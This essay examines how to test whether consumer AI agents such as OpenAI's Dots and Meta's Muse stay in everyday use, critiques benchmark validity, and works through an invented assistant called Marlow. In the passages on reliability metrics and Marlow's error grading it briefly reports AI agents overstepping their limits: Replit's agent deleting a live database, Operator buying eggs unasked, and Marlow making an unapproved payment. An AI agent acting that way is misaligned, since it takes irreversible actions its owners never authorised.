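Studies of chatbot use suggest which tasks people already bring to AI. In a poll of American adults described in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information. Writing came next, at 32%, followed by advice at 30% and technical tasks at 18%. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages found that practical guidance, information and writing made up the largest share. Epoch AI concluded that most people used the chatbot as a better search engine and a writing aid, not as an agent.

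The pattern of use depends on the product. The Information compared OpenAI's study with one Anthropic published the same day about Claude, its far smaller chatbot. Coding accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT's use but 36.9% of Claude's. A test designed for Claude's users would mostly cover the wrong tasks for ChatGPT's users.

The tasks that companies show on stage differ from the most common request, which is to look up a fact. OpenAI's examples for ChatGPT Agent included building a financial model and shopping for a meal. An agent that takes minutes to click through web pages is also a poor tool for looking up a fact.

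These studies record what people did in 2025 with the tools they had, and few people ask a chatbot to book a table if it can't. The studies are therefore weak evidence that people don't want agents. They are better evidence of which jobs a new agent would have to take over from a chatbot that already does them quickly. The best openings are probably jobs that a chatbot can't do, such as watching for something to change while the user is busy.

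### Dots and Muse

The personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in September 2026 are meant for this kind of job. Meta introduced Muse on 8 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as a chat resembling a text thread, with an agent that runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud and takes more initiative than a chatbot. OpenAI released Dots on 29 September, at first for subscribers to its more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a "dot" also has its own cloud computer and keeps working on its owner's goals between conversations.

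An agent that takes the initiative partly avoids the problem of users not knowing what to ask. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* liked best what the dot did unasked, and reported that it had already spotted something the reviewer had missed. Muse avoids what Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, calls the "intimidating blank page" by greeting new users with a mascot. But an agent that starts conversations can become a nuisance, so a tester should measure what share of its unrequested messages the user acted on and what share they ignored.

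Reviewers disagree about what the agents Dots and Muse are for. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, was confused that Dots was a cute character but mainly helped with office work. On stage, Altman had called booking plane tickets a "trivial" job for such an agent and promised something more ambitious. Siegler warned that people may not use a product that does everything, because they don't know where to start. He preferred Muse, which is plainly for consumers, and had once used it to book plane tickets. His friend Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, preferred Dots and could not see the point of Muse. Siegler thought they disagreed because Newton was building a business, while he himself was just playing around on the internet.

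Two people thought better of Dots after using it for several days. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, used it more and more after the launch, and found that it asked for access to new tools at a comfortable pace. His complaints suggest that he had plenty for it to do. He wanted several dots for different projects, and a way to move between his three Macs without authorising each one separately. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, read OpenAI's announcement several times without seeing what was new, since he already used AI with his documents and calendar. He began to see the difference after a few days of experiments. If an experienced user takes days to recognise what the product is for, many others will probably give up first.

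These reviews can't show whether people will keep using Dots. In the first month, OpenAI did not count Dots against users' allowances, so they may have used it heavily in October partly because it was free. OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 plan only on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*), so nobody on that plan has had it for four weeks yet.

#### Reading Muse's numbers

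Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026), reprinted from TechCrunch, gives retention figures from Sensor Tower, a market-research firm. Of Muse's American users, 30% were still using the app after seven days and 23% after 14. Rival AI apps averaged 19% and 16%.

Muse's lead was shrinking, however. Between the seventh day and the fourteenth, Muse lost 23% of its remaining users and its rivals lost 16%. If both kept losing users at those rates, Muse's advantage would disappear after about six weeks. Losses usually slow as the less interested people leave, so this may never happen, but two weeks is too short to tell. The same figures make ChatGPT Agent's collapse look less unusual. It kept at most a quarter of its peak users, which is close to what popular AI apps keep after two weeks. The two measures differ, though, because Sensor Tower followed people who had just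 installed an app, while ChatGPT Agent's four million users already paid for ChatGPT.

The daily figures are easier to misread, because new users can keep the count high even if nobody stays. An app that gains 100,000 users a day and loses each of them after ten days will level off at a million daily users for as long as the advertising continues. On 16 October Muse had 2.5 million daily users, 15% more than a week earlier. It had gained nearly 11 million downloads in 40 days, and Meta was spending an estimated 39% of its advertising budget on it. Growth like this shows that Meta can get people to try an app. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) adds that a share of the advertising budget doesn't reveal how many dollars this took.

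The definition of a user matters too. According to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. The others might have been reading messages that Muse sent them. They may have found the agent useful without giving it instructions, or may only have tapped on a notification. For an agent that acts unprompted, it is better to count the people who used something it produced.

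#### The Muse Charm

Meta's Muse Charm puts the Muse agent in a pocket device with a two-inch touchscreen, two cameras and its own 5G connection. According to Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026), it is meant to let its owner use Muse quickly without taking out a phone. The baseline is therefore the Muse app, which can already do the same jobs. Any advantage has to come from saving the few seconds it takes to get out a phone and open the app, or from working when the owner has left the phone at home.

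This makes the Charm unusually easy to test. A tester can ask owners to note, each time they use it, what they asked for and whether their phone was within reach. If the phone was nearly always within reach and owners use the Charm less after the first weeks, they had a use for Muse but not for the device. If they start going out without a phone, the Charm will have done what the Humane AI Pin was meant to do. The Charm is too new for us to know either result.

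### A test that takes five weeks

The same method works for any general agent. It starts with what people already do, because people who start with the product tend to invent tasks to suit it.

1. *Record a week of tasks.* Each participant notes every small job as it comes up, with the time it took and the tool they used. They should not know yet which product they will be testing. A single week misses bills, birthdays and travel, so it helps to go through the previous three months of their calendar as well.

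2. *Count how often each task recurs*, and estimate how much time the agent would save on it. The invented diary below comes from one person. The times with the agent include instructing it, checking the result and repairing failures.

| Task | How often | Usual time | The person's own time with the agent | Saved in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put dates from school emails in the calendar | 5 times a week | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
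| Order groceries | Once a week | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Compare flights | Every four months | 20 minutes | 11 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Look up a fact | 20 times a week | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | minus 2 hours |

The school emails are the best reason for this person to keep the agent, though comparing flights would make the best stage demonstration. The person would do better to keep looking up facts in the usual way.

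3. *Check whether the person recognises the task.* Before showing the participants anything, the tester describes the product in the maker's own words and asks which jobs in the diary they would give it. Suppose that only three people in twenty pick the school emails, although the agent handles them well. The product then has a use that its maker has failed to explain. If nobody's diary contains a suitable task, a better explanation won't help.

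4. *Test the product on the tasks that remain*, several times each and against the participant's usual method. Tasks that fail here drop out, and the maker learns that reliability or delay was the obstacle.

5. *Hand over the product and leave people alone for at least four weeks.* The tester should not send reminders, because a reminder supplies the recognition that the test is trying to measure. The participants should pay the normal price, or at least know what it will be.

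6. *Measure retention task by task.* The useful figure is the share of participants who, in the fourth week, used the agent for a task from their own diary and kept the result. A scheduled task that runs every morning should count only if somebody read what it produced. A person whose only suitable task comes up once a month needs a longer test, since silence in the fourth week may just mean that the task had not come up.

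As with success rates, small groups give only rough estimates. If 8 people out of 20 are still using the agent in the fourth week, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The tester can still learn why people stopped by asking each of the other 12 what they did instead the last time the task came up.

A tester who has another week can take the product away from the people who kept using it and see what they do. Those who ask for it back or go to some trouble to replace it had a use for it, while those who don't notice it's gone were probably using it out of habit or politeness.

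## How to build an evaluation that predicts everyday use

The five-week test needs a finished product and patient participants. Makers and reviewers often want an answer sooner, so they usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic score. A benchmark has *predictive validity* if its scores predict a later outcome, which for a consumer agent is whether owners still use it weeks or months after setting it up.

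In principle, a simple way to test whether an evaluation predicts everyday use is to score several products before release, wait a few months, and check whether the higher-scoring ones kept more of their users. The 2025 and 2026 studies described here instead compare scores with a reviewer's verdict, with what people achieve when they use the system, or with another benchmark.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

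Most agent benchmarks test a language model inside software that the researchers wrote, so they leave out most of the product. A benchmark of the AI Pin's language model would have revealed nothing about the heat or the missing timer. Benchmarks also tend to state each task once, clearly and completely, whereas customers phrase the same request in many ways and omit details.

A success rate also leaves out the user's time. A booking that takes the user ten seconds counts the same as one that takes ten minutes of answering questions and checking. Even the Princeton reliability study, which measures much more than success, leaves out cost and delay. Nor does a success rate compare the agent with users doing the task themselves. Completing 90% of errands is less impressive if the agent's owner could do nearly all of them on a phone in less time.

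### How well scores have tracked results

Coding allows a fairly direct comparison, because automatic tests and experienced developers can evaluate the same code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests of a well-known coding benchmark, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed.

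Maintainers also rejected about a third of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. After METR adjusted for this, the agents still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the automatic tests. GPT-5 was also much weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which the automatic tests could not detect. METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest of them dates from 2025. The gap does show that passing the tests was a lower standard than being useful to the people who maintain the code.

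With a chatbot, the user does part of the work, which can change how systems compare. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 exam questions with the help of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate. The gap fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Ambiguous questions from users reduced GPT-4o's advantage, and users of Llama caught some of its mistakes.

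Across individual questions, a model's accuracy when tested alone had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of the people using it. Chang and colleagues would have expected about 0.9 if the two had measured the same thing. The exact figures won't carry over, because both models are now old and exam questions differ from everyday tasks. The reasons for the gap probably still apply, because people still ask incomplete questions.

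#### Simulated customers

Agent benchmarks often include a customer for the agent to talk to, usually played by another language model because real people are slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with 451 real people across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The simulated customers gave all the details at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, which inflated the agent's success rate. They also gave the agent higher ratings than real people did.

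The benchmark's pass or fail mark was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversation. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether they would use the agent again, the closest these studies come to measuring retention. But an answer given after one role-played errand is weak evidence of whether the same person would still be using a product in the sixth week of owning it.

A simulation can come close to an agent's average success rate with real people and still be far off on particular tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) picked 18 shopping tasks on which an agent succeeded 50% of the time on average with simulated customers. With American participants, it succeeded 45% of the time. But on the tasks that had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 31% of the time with people, and on those that had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded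 39% of the time. Some of the first difference is chance, since a task that fails five times out of five has probably been unlucky, but chance is less likely to explain the second.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with its own staff might never discover this gap. On the benchmark's full set of shopping tasks, changing the model that simulated the customer moved the same agent's score from 67% to 76%.

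Researchers are trying to make simulated users more like real ones, with uneven results so far. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), real people succeeded 61% of the time. When Llama simulated the user, an uncalibrated simulator came closer to 61% than the calibrated ones did.

#### Whether rankings hold

Buyers often care less about a product's exact score than about which product is best. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that researchers should judge a benchmark by whether its ranking holds on tasks outside it. Its main evidence comes from a 149-team contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. On the planning part, teams' ranks on the public tasks had a correlation of 0.69 with their ranks on hidden tasks. On the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, so the public ranks did not predict the hidden ones, but this figure is based on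 only 13 teams and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

Patel and colleagues propose three checks of increasing difficulty, which a tester of consumer agents could borrow:

- Hide a random part of the tasks and see whether the ranking on the rest still holds.
- Hide a whole category. An agent that ranks first on restaurant bookings may not rank first on calendars.
- Reword the requests, rename things and add irrelevant details.

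They would trust a ranking if the correlation stayed above 0.85 on most of these checks, but they concede that there is too little evidence so far to settle the matter.

Showing that an evaluation predicts scores on other evaluations doesn't show that it predicts everyday use. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between GDPval, an established benchmark of professional work, and its own automatically generated benchmarks for various occupations. The paper also compares predictions of where AI could save people time with how much they use Claude, and the predictions exceeded the use in every group of occupations.

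Some benchmarks are now so easy that they no longer separate the best products. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up coding benchmark, the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks. If nearly every leading product gets the same score, the score cannot predict which one people will keep. Such a test is still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken something that used to work.

### Good tools that people seldom used

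Use can be low even when people have the tool in front of them and a reason to use it. For *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomly assigning some grades to practise maths with Khan Academy, an online learning service, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Pupils practised in sessions their schools already required, which removed the usual barriers of cost, time and access.

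Of the pupils whose messages the researchers could study, 96% tried the tutor at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

The Khan Academy programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier studies would predict for the same practice without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan emphasises a gain of 0.14, the estimate for pupils who took part for a full year. That figure is fair for the programme as a whole, but the practice exercises may account for all of it, because the trial could not separate their effect from that of the AI tutor.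 Many pupils in the comparison grades also used other practice software.

After Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Some ChatGPT subscribers didn't know Agent existed, but these pupils had seen the tutor and mostly chose not to ask it anything.

Low use limits how much a better tutor could have helped. If an update raised the share of good explanations from 80% to 100%, a pupil who consults the tutor after 17% of mistakes would get a better explanation for about 3% of all mistakes. A benchmark of explanations would show a big improvement that the pupil would hardly notice.

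A Stanford trial had the same problem with younger children. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that the goal was two 30-minute sessions a week with an AI reading tutor. Children averaged two to three minutes a week in one school district and five to ten in another, with the higher figures for children who had a person to encourage them. Reading scores did not differ meaningfully whether or not children had this encouragement. The trial did not compare children who used the tutor with children who didn't, so it can't show whether the tutor works. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," said Carly Robinson, who led it.

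AI tutors seem to help in some settings. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in Ghana in which two weekly sessions with a maths chatbot at school brought gains of about 0.36 standard deviations. A companion experiment in the same Tennessee district, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave more than 6,000 pupils practice software with or without AI support. Those with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right.

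Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen, engaged student, but that most students don't use it that way. Benchmarks miss this problem because their simulated users always show up and ask for help. Schoolchildren in remedial maths are a hard case, and people who buy an assistant have at least chosen it. But buyers can also stop using it at any time, while the pupils could not leave the room.

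### The procedure, with an invented assistant

Marlow is an imaginary voice assistant that clips to a jacket and costs $150. Its maker announces that it completes 92% of the tasks on a public benchmark of web errands. A team wants to know, before release, how many owners will still use it after three months.

#### 1. Draw the tasks from real requests

The team asks 25 people to keep a diary for a week and collects 1,000 requests, or 40 each. It uses diaries because logs from an existing assistant, though cheaper and much larger, contain only what people have learned to ask that assistant. Logs from an old version of Siri, for example, would be full of requests to set timers.

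Of the requests in the diaries, 30% are for timers and reminders, 30% for facts, 20% for messages, 10% for music and 10% for errands on websites. The public benchmark covers only the errands. The team picks 12 requests of each kind, because a proportional sample of the same size would include only six errands, and it will restore the true proportions later. The team keeps vague requests such as "book the usual place" because customers will make them, though testers are often tempted to throw them out because they are hard to grade.

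#### 2. Test the product that customers will get

The team uses a Marlow from the production line, with an ordinary account and a normal mobile connection, indoors and on the street. Nobody will use Marlow in a laboratory, although results there would be easier to repeat. This step requires little beyond a phone contract and time to walk around. It goes wrong when a tester accepts a specially prepared unit or takes so long that an update changes the product halfway through.

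The team first states the errands as clearly as the benchmark does. Marlow completes 49 of 60 attempts, or 82%. Most of the shortfall from 92% comes from login pages and websites that take too long to load.

#### 3. Repeat and reword

Next, the team makes every request five times, each time in a different participant's words. Errands now succeed 42 times out of 60, or 70%. With so few attempts, the drop from 49 could be chance, but it is about the same as the drop the Princeton study found from rewording requests. Only four of the 12 errands succeed all five times.

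The evaluation takes 360 runs, about 12 hours at two minutes each. The team needs to repeat tasks to learn whether owners could predict which errands will fail, although new tasks would tell it more about the average success rate. It must decide how to count attempts before testing starts, because a tester who quietly retries after a failure ends up measuring the best attempt, which is what a launch video shows.

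#### 4. Time the person as well as the machine

Marlow takes six minutes on an average errand, and its user spends two and a half of those minutes giving instructions, answering its questions and checking the result. The team records ordinary participants because its own testers have become unusually quick after hundreds of runs. Recording each participant takes an afternoon. The usual mistake is to stop timing when Marlow reports that it has finished, before the user has checked the result.

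#### 5. Compare it with a phone

The same participants also do the same jobs in their usual way, on a phone. Half of them use the phone first, because people are quicker at booking a table the second time. The savings below assume that the user goes back to the phone after every failure.

| Request (invented figures) | Times a week | Success rate | User's time with Marlow | Time with a phone | Saved per week |
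|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer or reminder | 12 | 95% | 8 seconds | 7 seconds | minus 16 seconds |
| Fact | 12 | 90% | 14 seconds | 15 seconds | minus 6 seconds |
| Message | 8 | 85% | 16 seconds | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Music | 4 | 85% | 12 seconds | 16 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Errand | 4 | 70% | 150 seconds | 240 seconds | 72 seconds |

Marlow succeeds 88% of the time when each type of request is weighted by how often people make it, which is close to its benchmark score. Yet it saves its owner only about one minute a week. If it succeeded 92% of the time on every type of request, it would save about five minutes.

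The choice of baseline affects the result. Participants set a timer in 7 seconds by asking their phone's own assistant. If the team had made them do it by hand, which takes 15 seconds, the product would have seemed to save 75 seconds a week on timers alone.

#### 6. Grade errors by what they cost

Marlow failed 18 of the 60 reworded errands. Participants noticed 15 of these failures at once. In the other three, Marlow booked a table for the wrong day, sent an order to an old address and made a payment that nobody had approved. Each took about 20 minutes to fix, on top of redoing the errand. At that rate, an owner with four errands a week would each week lose an average of four minutes fixing such mistakes, and spend about three minutes more on errands with Marlow than without it.

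With three errors in 60, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 14%, so Marlow might save its owner 15 seconds a week or waste ten minutes, and neither is a good reason to keep it.

The team measures harm in minutes so that it can be included directly in the comparison with the phone. A scale of low, medium and high harm would cover damage that time can't measure, but somebody would have to decide how much each level counts. Reading the records is the main expense. An AI judge can sort them, but a person should read every case that might be serious. The team should also set a limit on unapproved payments, and savings elsewhere should not make up for exceeding it.

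#### 7. Give it to untrained people for several weeks

The team now recruits 100 people who buy a Marlow at the normal price and may return it after six weeks. Of these, 94 use it in the first week, 38 in the third, and 22 in the sixth. With 100 participants, the sixth-week result is consistent with a true usage rate of between 15% and 31%.

Most of the 22 use Marlow while cooking or cycling, when it is awkward to take out a phone. Timing the tasks had not revealed this benefit, which is a good reason to run a field trial even when the earlier results look bad. The trial's main drawback is that it delays the release by six weeks. Its results are unreliable if the participants are fans of the company or if the team leaves out people who stop replying.

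#### 8. Write down the forecast and check it

Before release, the team writes down that it will measure the share of people who set up a Marlow in the first month and use it for at least one task in their twelfth week. Use was still falling at the end of the trial, so the team forecasts 15%, with a range of 8% to 25%. The marketing department expected 60% after reading the benchmark score.

This step takes almost no effort, but few companies have much incentive to do it. The team should give the forecast and its definition of a user to somebody outside the project, so that it can't easily switch to a more flattering count later. The dispute over whether Rabbit's 5,000 users were daily or simultaneous shows how much the definition can matter.

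Suppose 12% of the first month's owners still use Marlow in their twelfth week. The forecast would be right, but one correct forecast with a wide range is weak evidence that the method works. With 20 products, the correlation between forecast and actual retention would have to be above about 0.44 for anyone to be confident that it wasn't chance.

A company with only one product can learn something faster by comparing its owners. If those whose first ten requests succeeded were much more likely to keep using it, reliability probably matters for retention. But enthusiastic owners may both phrase requests more carefully and keep using the product longer, which would skew the comparison. Releasing a more reliable version to a random half of new owners would avoid this problem.

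### Could reliability metrics have flagged three known failures?

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues examine Replit's deletion of a live database, Operator's purchase of eggs, and the illegal advice given by a chatbot that New York City launched to help businesses. For each failure, they name two of their metrics that would have given a warning, and they conclude that systematic testing could have identified all three problems before release.

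The team argues that a consistency test would have caught the chatbot giving different answers to the same question. But *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (The Markup, 2024), which the study cites, reports that all ten journalists who asked whether landlords must accept housing vouchers got the same wrong answer. The chatbot had given a reporter the right answer at least once, but those ten wrong answers would count as perfectly consistent. The team also names calibration, but measuring it requires someone to mark the answers right or wrong, and a lawyer who did that would have found the problem without either metric.

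A test of whether Operator asks before buying would find the fault only if the tester ran enough purchases. The study ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. A fault that occurs once in a thousand purchases would have about a 12% chance of appearing in 130 runs.

The proposed test for Replit checks whether it still follows an instruction not to delete the database when a tester rewords the instruction or changes the task. The test is sensible, but it could have helped only if someone had thought of it before the accident.

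A more serious weakness is that Rabanser and colleagues matched their metrics to the three failures after they knew what had gone wrong, and did not run the metrics on the products. With twelve metrics to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits almost any failure. They say they chose the metrics before running their experiments so that they could not steer the result. That was good practice, but it does not remove this weakness from their claim about the three failures. The PREreview reviewer questioned how the study weights its metrics and measures confidence, but did not raise this problem.

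The team also did not count how many sound products its metrics would have flagged. If each of the twelve metrics wrongly flagged 5% of sound products, independently of the others, at least one would flag 46% of them. At 20% each, that figure would be 93%. If 10 agents in 100 were heading for a serious failure, and the metrics flagged all 10 along with half of the sound ones, only 18% of the flagged agents would be heading for a serious failure, and makers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

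The study's results suggest that false alarms would be common. It found low consistency in every model it tested, so a strict consistency threshold would probably have stopped most agents of the time, including coding agents that people used every day with good results. The New York chatbot, however, might have passed. The study also leaves out delay, so its metrics could not have flagged the slowness of the AI Pin.

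The team could easily test the claim fairly by choosing a threshold for each metric, scoring the next 30 agents on the day of release, and counting after six months how many flagged and unflagged agents had caused serious harm. Before running their experiment, Patel and colleagues set a useful example by publishing the conditions under which they would consider their argument refuted.

### Why forecast continued use, and for which products

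An evaluation like Marlow's forecasts whether people who already own a product will keep using it, because that depends much more on the product than sales do. Sales also depend heavily on price, advertising and shops. No test of Muse would have predicted its nearly 11 million downloads without information about Meta's advertising plans.

A forecast of everyday use should state the product's price and how people got it, since both can affect who keeps using it. It also has to count people who return the product. If 25 of 100 buyers return it and 30 of the other 75 still use it after three months, retention is 30%, but a company that counts only current owners can report 40%.

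Choosing the products is harder. The AI Pin and the R1 are famous because they failed, so almost any feature they share will look like a cause of failure. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) have a similar problem on a larger scale in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, which collects 28 cases from fields such as education, healthcare and software where good test results did not lead to real benefits. One is a widely used hospital system for detecting sepsis, which missed 67% of cases despite strong results in its developer's own tests. They conclude that the gap is systematic, but their list includes only cases where the gap appeared, so it cannot show how often products with good scores also turn out well.

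Mondal and Bhardwaj's definition of the outcome is more useful for choosing what to measure. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the AI, and they want evaluators to follow it over time and report it separately for different groups. This is similar to measuring usefulness against a baseline. In their hypothetical example, a coding assistant passes 89% of its tests and helps engineers finish tickets 32% faster, so a standard evaluation would support buying it. They would first ask how it affects junior engineers, the security team and the people who use the finished software.

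To find out whether a test predicts use, someone has to run it on products that people kept as well as on those they abandoned. Choosing famous successes like the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, Codex and the new Siri for the first group would bias the sample. It would be better to set a rule in advance, such as testing every assistant or agent that a large retailer starts to stock in a given year. Consumer organisations that already buy and test products are well placed to do this. They could score each product on the day it goes on sale and survey its owners six months later.
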